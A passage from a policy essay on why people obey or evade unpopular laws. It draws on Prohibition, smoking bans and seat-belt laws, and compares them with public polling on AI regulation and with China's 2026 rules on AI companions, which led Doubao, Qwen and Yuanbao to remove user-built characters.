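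The researchers also varied whether the doctor's trial was fair. Students noticed the difference, but it did not significantly affect their willingness to accept the verdict or whether they took a pen. This fits the idea that fair procedure matters less to people with strong moral convictions, though a study this small could easily have missed an effect.

In a second experiment, 106 adults tossed a coin in private and reported the result, knowing that tails would give them a chance to earn extra money. Of those who had first described an immoral act that angered them, 76% reported tails, as did 61% of those who had described an ordinary Tuesday. Mullen and Nadler compared each group with the 50% expected from honest reporting, and only the first group differed significantly. But the thesis is about the difference between the groups, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one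 time in five.

Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig (2010), in *The Disutility of Injustice*, tested the moral credibility thesis with real criminal cases. They told adults about outcomes that clashed with most people's sense of justice, and asked them, before and after, whether they would report an offence, give evidence to the police or take a legal ban as a sign that the banned act was wrong. People became less willing to help or defer to the law. A second study, which compared people who had read the cases with a random group who had not, found the same. So did an analysis of a national survey of people with recent experience of the criminal courts. Bowers and Robinson describe the changes as incremental, and say nobody should expect a short experiment to overturn decades of impressions.

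All three studies measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. Christopher Slobogin and Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein raised this and other objections in *Putting Desert in Its Place* (2013), which reports seven studies of their own. They found that people largely agree on which traditional crimes are worse than others, but agree much less on how much punishment each deserves. A legislature that wants sentences to match public opinion may therefore find that the public disagrees about them.

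Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein also found that people's willingness to obey did not reliably rise when the law's punishments came closer to their own views. When people did become less willing to obey, ignoring their views about what punishment offenders deserve probably did no more harm than ignoring their views about other aims, such as preventing crime. The two researchers concluded that following public views about deserved punishment would probably reduce crime only slightly, if at all.

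Their criticism weakens the flouting thesis more than the simpler claim that people tend to break laws they disagree with. The gap between 62% and 10% in Jacob's survey is large even if part of it reflects drivers' excuses. The evidence that one bad law leads people to break unrelated ones comes mostly from stated intentions and from experiments involving pens and coin tosses.

Spillover may also be limited mainly to similar norms. In laboratory experiments, Goerg, Himmler and König (2024), in *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*, found that seeing someone break one norm led people to break others, mainly when the norms seemed similar. The effect spread to less similar norms when observers had first had the chance to break the original one themselves. By that logic, a teenager who gets round a chatbot's age check is more likely to try to get round a gambling site's than to start shoplifting.

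### Lawbreakers don't report one another

A strict law can undermine its own enforcement even if nobody loses respect for the legal system. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson show this with a model in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2017). Each person chooses how far to go in some activity, such as evading tax, and then meets a partner at random. People prefer partners who behave much as they do.

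Someone who keeps to a legal limit has a reason to report a partner who exceeds it, because the authorities will fine the partner and force him down to the limit, which is closer to her own behaviour. People who exceed the limit themselves stay silent, since a report would draw attention to them.

In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 30 break a moderate limit. The 70 who comply are possible informants, so a lawbreaker who meets one of the other 99 residents at random has a 70/99 chance, or about 71%, of meeting a possible informant. If the town adopts a strict limit that 70 people break, only 30 possible informants are left, and the chance falls to 30/99, or about 30%.

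If every informant makes a report and the fine is 10, the expected fine drops from 7.1 under the moderate limit to 3.0 under the strict one. A woman who would gain 5 by going over the limit therefore obeys the moderate one but breaks the strict one. If ten more people then break it too, only 20 informants remain and the expected fine falls to about 2.0, which tempts still more people.

The town's officials might not notice, because the expected number of reports is about 21 under both the moderate limit (30 × 70/99) and the strict one (70 × 30/99). An official who counted reports would think enforcement was working as well as before, although each lawbreaker's risk of being reported had fallen by more than half.

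In the inequality, moral disagreement therefore lowers *M* for the people who disagree. It also lowers *p* for everyone, because fewer people make reports.

Strictness also affects how far lawbreakers go. A lawbreaker who meets an informant ends up at the limit whatever she chose. Her choice matters only when she meets another lawbreaker, so she has a reason to behave as other lawbreakers do. Acemoglu and Jackson find that tighter limits, bigger fines and better policing all restrain law-abiding people but lead those who still break the law to exceed the limit by more. They conclude that gradual tightening can work better. A moderate limit keeps most people within the law, their behaviour lowers what others regard as normal, and the next limit then requires a smaller change.

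The model depends on witnesses who can report violations, so it fits tax evasion by a business with employees better than a private conversation with a chatbot. Someone who uses an AI companion has no human partner who might report her, though the company that runs the companion can see what she does.

### Prohibition

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which took effect in January 1920, banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, though not drinking them. The Volstead Act, which put the amendment into practice, covered anything with at least 0.5% alcohol. Some supporters had expected beer and light wine to stay legal, so the act turned people who might have backed a ban on spirits into customers of bootleggers.

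Nobody kept records of illegal alcohol sales during Prohibition, so the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated consumption from deaths, arrests for drunkenness and admissions to mental hospitals. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), they found that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose to between 60% and 70% over the next several years. Consumption stayed near that level just after repeal and took roughly another decade to return to what it had been before Prohibition.

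Prohibition therefore did cut drinking. On these estimates, people were still drinking about a third less in its last years than before it began, though the estimates are indirect and can't separate the ban's effect from other changes. In a later study, Angela Dills and Miron estimated that national prohibition reduced deaths from cirrhosis by only 10–20%. But a public health official who looked only at consumption could reasonably have called the policy a partial success.

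Prohibition failed politically, even though it began with more formal support than almost any AI rule is likely to get. A constitutional amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states. Thirteen years later the country repealed it, the only amendment it has ever repealed. The Depression helped the case for repeal, because a legal drinks industry was expected to bring jobs and tax revenue.

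Bowers and Robinson suggest that Prohibition made the law lose its moral credibility and so led to more crime of other kinds. Crime may well have risen, but the illegal trade itself could account for much of the increase. Bootleggers could not sue a rival over an unpaid debt, and they had plenty of money for bribes. Both problems could have arisen even if ordinary drinkers still respected other laws, such as the law against burglary.

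### Rules that people came to accept

Other unpopular restrictions on everyday habits have gained support after they took effect. Ireland banned smoking in workplaces, including pubs, in March 2004. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues (2006) surveyed Irish smokers before and after the ban. Even among these smokers, whom the ban directly affected, support for a total ban rose from 13% to 46% for pubs and from 45% to 77% for restaurants. The share who reported seeing people smoke in pubs fell from 98% to 5%.

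One explanation, from Richard McAdams, whose work Nadler summarises, is that smokers took such laws as a sign that most people now found smoking around others offensive, and stopped because they expected someone nearby to object. The state had to do very little to enforce the laws. In Acemoglu and Jackson's terms, the other people in a pub are possible informants. Law may also make people notice harms they had overlooked, and Bilz and Nadler give the regulation of cigarettes as an example.

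Laws can get too much credit for changes in attitudes. *Law, Psychology, and Morality* asks whether people clean up after their dogs because cities require it, or whether cities passed those laws because owners' attitudes had already changed. It suggests that influence probably runs both ways. Irish attitudes to smoking had also been hardening before 2004, but a slow trend can't easily explain a jump of 33 percentage points in about a year.

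Seat-belt laws are a harder test because a belt mostly protects the person wearing it. When Britain made belts compulsory in front seats in 1983, use rose from about 40% to over 90% almost immediately. In the United States, about one person in seven wore a belt in the early 1980s, and roughly two-thirds of people opposed making belts compulsory in a 1984 Gallup poll. New York passed the first state law that year, and national use eventually reached about 90%, helped by decades of publicity and stricter enforcement.

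Massachusetts introduced a seat-belt law in 1986, but voters repealed it that November. The legislature passed another in 1994, and voters kept it. Such a repeal can therefore be temporary, at least when voters can still see that people in neighbouring states find the rule bearable.

Stockholm let people try an unpopular congestion charge before they voted on it. From January to July 2006, drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor each time they crossed into or out of the inner city at busy hours. Maria Börjesson and colleagues (2012) report in *The Stockholm congestion charges—5 years on* that traffic across the boundary fell by about 20%. About a third of residents had supported the charge beforehand, but 53% of the city's voters backed it in a referendum that September. By 2011, support had reached around 70%.

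However, several surrounding municipalities held their own votes, and a majority there opposed the charge. Many of their residents drove into the city for work, so they paid much of the cost but didn't live on the streets that became quieter.

### Mild penalties first

In *Gentle Nudges vs. Hard Shoves* (2000), the law professor Dan Kahan offers an explanation of why some of these rules took hold. Police officers, prosecutors and jurors share many of the attitudes a new law is meant to change. If the penalty is far harsher than they think the conduct deserves, officers don't enforce the law and jurors acquit. The public then sees people break the law without consequence, which makes the conduct look more acceptable than before.

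Officials will enforce a mild penalty because their sense of duty outweighs their slight reluctance to impose it. Suppose an officer thinks that driving without a seat belt deserves a $25 fine at most. She will probably still write a $50 ticket, but she may let the driver off if the law requires a month in jail. After she and her colleagues have written tickets for a few years, people start to see driving without a seat belt as a real offence. The legislature can then raise the fine to $100 without losing the officers' cooperation.

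Seat-belt fines and Stockholm's charge started small, as Kahan would advise. Congress did the reverse in 1929, when many people were already ignoring Prohibition, by raising the maximum prison sentence for a first offence of selling alcohol from six months to five years. Repeal came less than five years later. The Irish smoking ban fits Kahan's advice less well, since it carried fines of up to €3,000, but a smoker could comply by stepping outside for five minutes. How hard a rule is to follow may matter as much as the size of the penalty.

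Kahan's approach has drawbacks. A small fine can look like a price, as it may have to the parents who collected their children late from daycare. Gradual change also leaves people exposed to the harm while attitudes change, and makes little sense if a single violation could be catastrophic. Changes in attitude also don't always start with the law. Kahan himself connects the sudden hardening of American attitudes to drunk driving in the late 1980s with the campaign by Mothers Against Drunk Driving.

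### When opposition fades

People got used to the Irish smoking ban and the Stockholm congestion charge partly because they could notice the benefits. Smokers came home from the pub without smelling of smoke, and Stockholm residents had quieter streets. Prohibition's main benefit was fewer deaths from liver disease, but people could see the bootlegging and could not identify anyone the law had saved.

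Substitutes also mattered, and their effect depended on who supplied them. Irish smokers could legally go outside, and Stockholm drivers could legally take a train. For American drinkers, the nearest substitute for legal whisky was illegal whisky, and every purchase paid someone to keep breaking the law. This is the worst form of displacement, because the new suppliers had no reason to follow any safety rules.

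The reason people oppose a rule probably matters most. Someone who finds a seat belt uncomfortable stops noticing it after a few weeks, but getting used to a rule does not by itself persuade someone who thinks it is morally wrong. In Mullen and Nadler's first experiment, the verdict affected students' willingness to accept the outcome only if they held strong moral convictions about abortion. Survey data on whether people oppose a rule, but not why, are therefore of little use for predicting whether the opposition will last.

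These examples make acceptance look easier than it is, because people remember the rules that survived. Of the people Jacob interviewed, two-thirds approved of the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit but fewer than half kept to it. The penalties were mild. Congress had imposed the limit in 1974 to save fuel during an oil crisis. After the crisis, drivers could see the extra minutes on every journey much more easily than the fuel they saved, and Congress repealed the limit in 1995.

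## Which AI rules run against public opinion?

Polls repeatedly find that most people say they want more regulation of AI, so strict AI rules generally start with majority support. A strict rule isn't necessarily unpopular, and anyone who thinks a particular rule goes against public opinion needs evidence about that rule. Even a popular rule may be unpopular with the people who have to give something up because of it.

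### Preferences in seven countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features the researchers vary at random.

Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. These features varied at random, so the researchers could work out how much each one affected people's choices.

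People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but these preferences were about a quarter as large.

The 12-point gap slightly understates the preference for safety. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so those choices don't show which aim people preferred. In the remaining pairs, the figures imply that safety beat innovation about 60% of the time, a clear but not overwhelming preference.

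The results also varied by country. The preference for safety was weakest in China and India, and in China it was too small to distinguish from zero. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms, while Indians and South Africans had no significant preference between firms and governments. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may give more weight to economic growth, and that people prefer firms to write the rules in countries where the state is less able to govern a complex technology.

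Many respondents seem to have had weak preferences. They chose the first proposal 56% of the time, so the order of the proposals affected their choices about as much as the difference between safety and innovation did. The order doesn't bias the averages, because the proposals' features varied at random in both positions. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, though preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

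Support for regulation in general was firmer. On a seven-point scale, people's agreement that AI requires regulation averaged 5.3, ranging from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China. Neither their political ideology nor their trust in government made a significant difference.

Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to comply with regulation that matches their preferences. They base this on earlier research, including Tyler's, and did not measure compliance themselves. Participants in the experiment also didn't have to give anything up, so a nurse, for example, could favor strict rules on military AI without losing anything she uses.

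### American opinion in late 2026

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

That majority looks fairly solid. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63%, even though people could also answer "not sure", which 16% did. But another September poll, described in Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026), found that only half of voters thought AI was moving too fast.

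Most Americans also want the government to do more to regulate AI. According to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% want more regulation and 12% want less. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans, independents and the heaviest AI users want more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% think the government has done too little. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% favour strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% favour minimal regulation to promote innovation. On these figures, deregulation is the AI policy most clearly at odds with American opinion.

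Public opinion is less clear on whether AI development should stop. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults favour an immediate pause until safety is proven. But the headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) is that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The wording may explain part of the difference, since "until safety is proven" gives people a reason to agree and makes the pause sound temporary.

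People can want a rule without trusting the authority that would make it. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said they could trust neither, a larger share than chose either party. Voters seem to want a less partisan regulator. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 74% want a bipartisan agency to regulate AI. Polls on AI regulation therefore mostly measure something close to moral agreement (*M*), not people's sense of duty towards whoever makes the rule (*D*).

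### Polls on companions

In February 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, polled over 2,000 registered voters on chatbots designed to form romantic or erotic relationships. MacKenzie, in *Voters Alarmed by AI Chatbots’ Impacts, Polling Finds*, reports that 82% agreed that the law should keep these chatbots from children under 16, and 68% agreed strongly. It is less clear whether voters want to ban them for adults. While 61% thought it unacceptable for companies to offer such chatbots at all, people often find something unacceptable, such as adultery, without wanting to ban it.

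In the National Parents Union's *PARENTS DEMAND REAL AI GUARDRAILS* (2026), 79% of parents said minors should need a parent's permission to use any chatbot. Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning parents barely differed. The Pew Research Center (2026) found lower support among adults in general for a similar restriction on social media, with nearly six in ten favoring a ban for under-16s.

### Rival polls on SB 1047

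In 2024, pollsters got almost opposite answers when they asked Californians about Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have required developers of the largest AI models to make plans for preventing disasters. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, a threshold above the estimated cost of any known model at the time, according to The American Prospect.

In July, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, polled 1,000 Californians. It told respondents the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken appropriate precautions, then summarised the arguments on both sides. In AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it.

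In August, the pollster Adam Rosenblatt surveyed 1,005 likely voters and found that 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it (Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). In the question, he warned that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't "implement orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California, but he gave no argument for the bill. In an earlier question, he had told respondents that AI could bring the state up to 11 million jobs.

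The California Chamber of Commerce promoted Rosenblatt's poll, and the senator who wrote the bill called the poll's question the most manipulative he had ever seen. The Chamber replied that the wording came directly from the bill. But most people would not picture a company that can spend $100 million training one model as a small start-up.

AIPI then wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of regulating AI. The resulting poll, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, found 62% in support and 25% opposed, close to the July figures. This suggests that most Californians leaned towards the bill once they had heard a case for each side, and that Rosenblatt's wording produced most of the opposition he found.

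Even so, many of them leaned only slightly, and how much support the bill seemed to have depended on the question. In AIPI's July survey, 59% supported the bill, but only 47% thought their state legislators should vote for it, and 38% were unsure. A later question in the same survey asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, and "not sure" was not a listed answer. On that question, 85% said the bill was just right or not aggressive enough.

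Support for an AI rule can hold up when people learn more about it. In 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults a briefing on several AI proposals, followed by the best arguments for and against each. One proposal would require AI programs to pass a government test before companies could use them for decisions such as hiring or lending. Majorities found the opposing arguments convincing, including the claim that so much caution would hurt innovation. But the program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 79% still favoured the test, close to the 81% of a year earlier.

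### Mild majorities and intense minorities

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (Brookings, *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill*, 2024), about two weeks after the joint poll found 62% in favour. He had little reason to fear losing votes over it, since 47% of voters had told AIPI in July that their representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote.

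The bill's opponents cared about it much more than voters did. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist to press Newsom for a veto, and the start-up investor Y Combinator hired its first lobbyist in California. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also urged him to veto it. The bill could affect the value of an AI investor's whole portfolio, while for voters it was one minor issue among dozens.

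OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic wrote that the benefits of an amended version probably outweighed its costs. Among tech workers in California, 64% supported the bill and 17% opposed it, according to AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*. A company's employees may be far more willing to accept a rule than its lobbyists suggest, though few of those workers would have had to carry out this bill's requirements.

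### Backing a rule for other people

Many of the people who support restricting AI companions don't want one themselves, so their support can't show whether people who do want one would obey the restriction.

Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have used AI for social or emotional purposes. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% of these users would miss it a lot, 40% would miss it a bit and 36% would not miss it at all. Those who would miss it a lot make up about 6.5% of internet-using adults (27% × 24%).

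A rule against romantic chatbots would affect even fewer people. In the same survey, reported in full in *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), 9% of these users had used AI for romantic chat in the previous six months. That is about 2.4% of internet-using adults. They would barely affect the results of a poll of the general public, but they would account for nearly all the evasion and displacement.

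Nobody seems to have asked these users whether they oppose restrictions. None of the survey's 80 questions concerned bans or regulation. Some users may want limits on a habit they worry about, as a minority of Irish smokers did before the smoking ban. Navigator Research found that heavy AI users want more regulation, but this is only weak evidence, because they may be thinking of deepfakes or job losses rather than AI companions.

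Age checks clearly show the gap between supporting a rule and having to follow it, because checks meant for children also apply to adults. Common Sense Media's *Adults Overwhelmingly Believe Children Need Age-Based Online Protections* reports that more than half of adults support age verification for AI, including companions, but that 35% worry about privacy and data security. An adult who supports age checks in a poll may be picturing a website that turns a teenager away, and may feel differently when the same website asks for a photo of her driving licence. Polls of adults can't show how teenagers respond to a ban.

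A large majority can still affect users indirectly. If most people around a user disapprove of romantic chatbots, she may feel some pressure to give hers up, but she can also not tell them. Majority support probably does more to protect a rule from repeal than to make users obey it.

### Support for the main kinds of rule

Pollsters have asked Americans far more about how companies should develop powerful AI than about who should be allowed to use it, and they have hardly asked affected users about any specific rule. Laws that deny AI systems any legal standing are a different case, because opinion on them depends partly on whether people think an AI could have interests. The American poll results below cover the other main kinds of rule.

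| Kind of rule | Support among the general public | Support among affected users | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests for AI that makes important decisions about people | 79% (Program for Public Consultation) | Unknown | Developers and organisations that use the AI |
| Safety duties for developers of frontier models | In California, 59–62% after hearing both sides (AIPI); 28% after hearing only objections (Rosenblatt) | Unknown | Developers |
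| A pause in developing advanced AI | Just under two-thirds, until safety is proven (Future of Life Institute); a preference for slowing over stopping (CBS News) | Unknown | Developers |
| Limits on who may use a frontier model | Unknown | Unknown | Developers and their customers |
| A ban on romantic chatbots for adults | Unknown, though 61% think it unacceptable to offer them (MacKenzie) | Unknown | Chatbot companies; users can evade the ban or switch products |
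| A ban on romantic chatbots for under-16s | 82% (MacKenzie) | Unknown | Chatbot companies; minors can evade the ban or switch products |
| Parental permission for minors to use any chatbot | Unknown, though 79% of parents agree (National Parents Union) | Unknown among minors | Chatbot companies, parents and minors |
| Age checks for AI | More than half (Common Sense Media) | Unknown | Chatbot companies and users of all ages |

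## What happened when China restricted AI companions?

Polls can't show what people do when they lose an AI companion because of a rule, but events in China in 2026 give some idea. The new Chinese rules allowed adults to keep their companions, but China's biggest chatbot companies removed them anyway.

### From the draft to the final measures

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025), published draft rules on 27 December 2025 and gave the public until 25 January to comment by email or post. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that China, unlike the United States, had not had highly publicised deaths linked to chatbots. But Chinese policy discussions frequently cited the case of Character.AI, an American companion company.

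The draft covered any AI product that imitated a human personality and interacted with people emotionally, which might have included a cheerful customer service bot. The final measures cover only sustained emotional interaction and exempt customer service, work assistants, education and similar tools that don't involve it.

The regulator also dropped a ban on imitating the relatives of older users, which Geopolitechs had analysed in *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* A widow of 75 can still talk to a chatbot modelled on her late husband. The final measures also leave out parents' right to demand the deletion of a child's chats with a virtual companion. Geopolitechs had asked what a company should do if a parent made this demand and a 15-year-old firmly objected. It is unclear whether public comments, companies or other parts of the government prompted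 these changes.

### What the measures require

The regulator and four other government bodies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The measures place the duties on the companies that provide the services, according to the full text translated by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 (2026) in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*.

The strictest duties protect minors. Companies may not offer them virtual partners, relatives or other intimate relationships, and need a parent's consent to offer other humanlike emotional services to children under 14. They must also take effective steps to identify minors and move them to a restricted mode.

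Other duties apply whatever the user's age. A company may not indulge users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, and it may not make replacing human contact a goal of the service. After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind users how long they have been talking. When users want to leave, the chatbot may not prolong the conversation to stop them.

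Companies also have to assess the safety of their service and send the results to the provincial regulator when they launch it, add features, or reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how the company handles users in crisis, how long people use the service, and their ages. App stores have to check that a company has done all this.

An adult may therefore have an AI boyfriend as long as the company meets these conditions. Companies can't easily tell when they meet them, however. When a companion remembers a user's bad day and asks about it the next morning, this is considerate, but it also gives her a reason to come back. 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a Chinese journal article, that the measures need clearer definitions of their central concepts. In early July, 吕 (2026) reported in *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”* that regulators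 had still not published detailed standards.

### Why companies removed more than they had to

Doubao, Qwen and Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao had let people build characters, called agents, by describing a personality, voice and background. All three withdrew the feature around the time the measures took effect. Doubao and Qwen removed every agent, including study and work tools that the measures exempt, which looks like a clear case of over-compliance.

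A ByteDance employee told the *Economic Observer* that the measures were the direct cause of the decision to take down Doubao's agents, and that the risk of keeping them was too great (republished by 虎嗅网 as *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连*, 2026). Users had made so many agents that ByteDance could not review them all to the required standard. Exempting agents made as tools would not have solved the problem, because some users had turned agents for practising spoken languages into romantic partners.

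A content safety specialist gave a simpler explanation in *AI情感陪伴新规施行在即，豆包、千问、元宝下架智能体服务* (李, 2026), saying that the companies took the agents down because they had not finished the required new safety assessments. If so, the removal could have been temporary, but the companies did not describe it that way.

The fines alone are very unlikely to have frightened ByteDance. Where no other law sets a penalty, the measures allow a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation harms someone's life or health. But regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service. That order probably accounts for most of the penalty, *F*, in the inequality.

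Doubao, the ByteDance app that included the companions, had 382 million monthly users in May, according to The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone*. ByteDance also owns Maoxiang, a separate companion app with about 3.9 million monthly users in June. By confining companions to Maoxiang, ByteDance limited the greatest legal risk to an app about a hundredth the size of Doubao. A lawyer quoted by 虎嗅网 called this kind of separation the cleanest solution available.

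MiniMax, whose app Xingye is also built around companions, told reporters it planned no major changes. ByteDance could drop companions from Doubao because they were a side feature, but they are the reason people use Xingye. Companies are therefore most likely to over-comply with a vague rule when they have little to lose by removing the feature.

Cost may have mattered too. People could talk to Doubao's characters for free, and voice and images had made each conversation much more expensive to run. Character.AI still had about 12 million monthly users when it filed for bankruptcy protection in October, but it was losing $8–9 million a month, according to 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026). The measures may have given Chinese companies a convenient time to drop a feature that was already losing money. The ByteDance employee's account counts against that, but it comes from one anonymous person.

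Regulators may not have wanted the characters removed. 杨 (2026) reports in *豆包、千问双双砍掉智能体功能，7月15日同步下线* that officials had briefed the platforms beforehand and asked them to verify minors' ages and prevent emotional manipulation. The article gives no source for this.

### How each company withdrew the feature

Yuanbao acted first, announcing the change in mid-June and removing its characters on 30 June. Qwen posted its notice on 3 or 4 July, depending on the report. Its user-built characters stopped working on 10 July, five days before its other agents, according to The Next Web (2026). The companies differed most in what they did with old conversations.

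| | Doubao | Qwen | Yuanbao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before characters stopped | 12 days | About a week | About two weeks |
| Old conversations | Readable until 15 October | Lost at shutdown | Not reported |
| Replacement offered | Maoxiang | None | None |

Doubao's arrangement was the most generous, but still awkward. In its notice, Doubao advised people to take screenshots or export the text, but the app had no button to export everything. One woman estimated that she had tens of thousands of messages, which she would have had to scroll through and select one by one.

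Article 16 of the measures requires companies to let people copy and delete their chat records, contrary to The Next Web's report that the measures give users no right to take their data with them. But Article 16 does not require the copying method to be convenient or other companies to accept the records. Qwen's users could not rely on it because their characters stopped working before the measures took effect.

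ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang. According to reports, a character's memory of past conversations did not transfer, but accounts differ on whether users could bring its settings with them. One user who tried Maoxiang gave up because of the advertisements and because she kept running out of "energy" after 15 to 20 minutes. She could then wait, watch an advertisement or pay 25 yuan a month.

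That makes Maoxiang an odd solution to emotional dependence. A company that charges people to keep talking to a companion has more reason to encourage dependence than one that offers companions as a free extra. But regulators can monitor a dedicated app more easily than millions of characters inside a general chatbot.

### Grief, protest and relief

Li Linlin, 24, exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. In Fortune's *'I still miss him'* (2026), an Associated Press report, she compares the loss to parents forcing a couple apart. Other users lost characters based on dead relatives. In 澎湃新闻's *发送“爷爷”后收到红色感叹号* (2026), Luo Mengmeng describes avoiding her AI grandfather the day before the shutdown, like someone afraid of injections who looks away before her turn.

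Some users complained to the companies, uninstalled the apps or uploaded old conversations to other apps to try to recreate their partners. Others used social media to urge people to phone the authorities. Yicai Global's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* reports that users suggested identity checks or paid access instead. They asked why adults should lose their companions if officials were worried about children.

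Many people suspected that the government restricted AI companions because it wanted women to have more babies. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer in Chengdu, told the Associated Press that any virtual app gets banned if it keeps women too engaged to give birth. The published measures don't mention births, and no official is known to have given this as a reason. But China has a policy of encouraging births, which helps explain why the theory spread.

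Some parents were relieved. *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (钟, 2026), an article from the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, includes a mother's account of a young son who talked to a chatbot late into the night, lost interest in playing outside and became irritable. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (Xinhua, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of over 8,500 minors, in which more than 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not real people. Both outlets belong to the state or the ruling party, so they had a reason to choose evidence that supported the measures.

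Some users who opposed the shutdown also gave evidence for the official concern. Chen, who had modelled a companion on her former boyfriend, exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. Sixth Tone reports that the chatting became an addiction and made her cling to the past. That is roughly the harm the measures describe, but she still said she would gladly pay to have the feature back.

Ruirui, a high school student, is a harder case. Classmates had bullied her about a condition affecting her legs. She instructed her AI companion not to look down on her, and talked to it for more than 200 days. When she mentioned her legs, it described an imaginary trip abroad where the two of them watched the sunset, rather than repeatedly telling her to go to hospital. Ruirui found comfort in this that she had not found at school, though a regulator might call it excessive indulgence.

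### After the shutdown

Many users who left Doubao and Qwen seem to have found legal substitutes. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports an influx of these users to several other chatbots, which began to require identity checks. 钟 found that the companion apps EVE and MoMood asked adults for their name, identity number and an emergency contact. Doubao's users had wanted ByteDance to respond to the measures in much the same way.

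This displacement could help regulators if the new apps follow the rules. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* warns that it may hinder them if people move to small apps that delay compliance. Even Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the measures took effect, said only that the app "may" require age verification.

Doubao users had until 15 October to save their conversations. There were no reports that ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent restored their characters, or that regulators amended the measures or told companies they had gone too far. On 5 November, *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, presented the measures as settled policy. Its main interviewee, a 27-year-old woman who had become dependent on a chatbot, had returned to counselling.

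*Crackdown on AI Lovers Ignites Heartbreak in China*, by Siu, Osawa and Yang, describes users considering how to pressure companies into bringing AI companions back. But angry users had little leverage, because ByteDance could lose all of them and still have hundreds of millions of people using Doubao for other things.

### Voice, reasons, notice and alternatives

The public had about four weeks to comment on the draft. But the draft did not ban companions for adults, so a Doubao user who read it in January would have had little reason to comment. ByteDance made the decision that affected Doubao users, and there is no sign that it consulted them. A regulator can hold an open consultation without giving people a say in how companies respond to the rule.

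Regulators published their reasons, which included harm to minors and threats to people's lives and health, but the companies were less forthcoming. Doubao attributed the change to "product function adjustments" in a notice partly reproduced in IT之家's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026). Users could tell from the matching dates that the law was involved, but they had to guess why it affected adults, and the birth-rate theory was one such guess.

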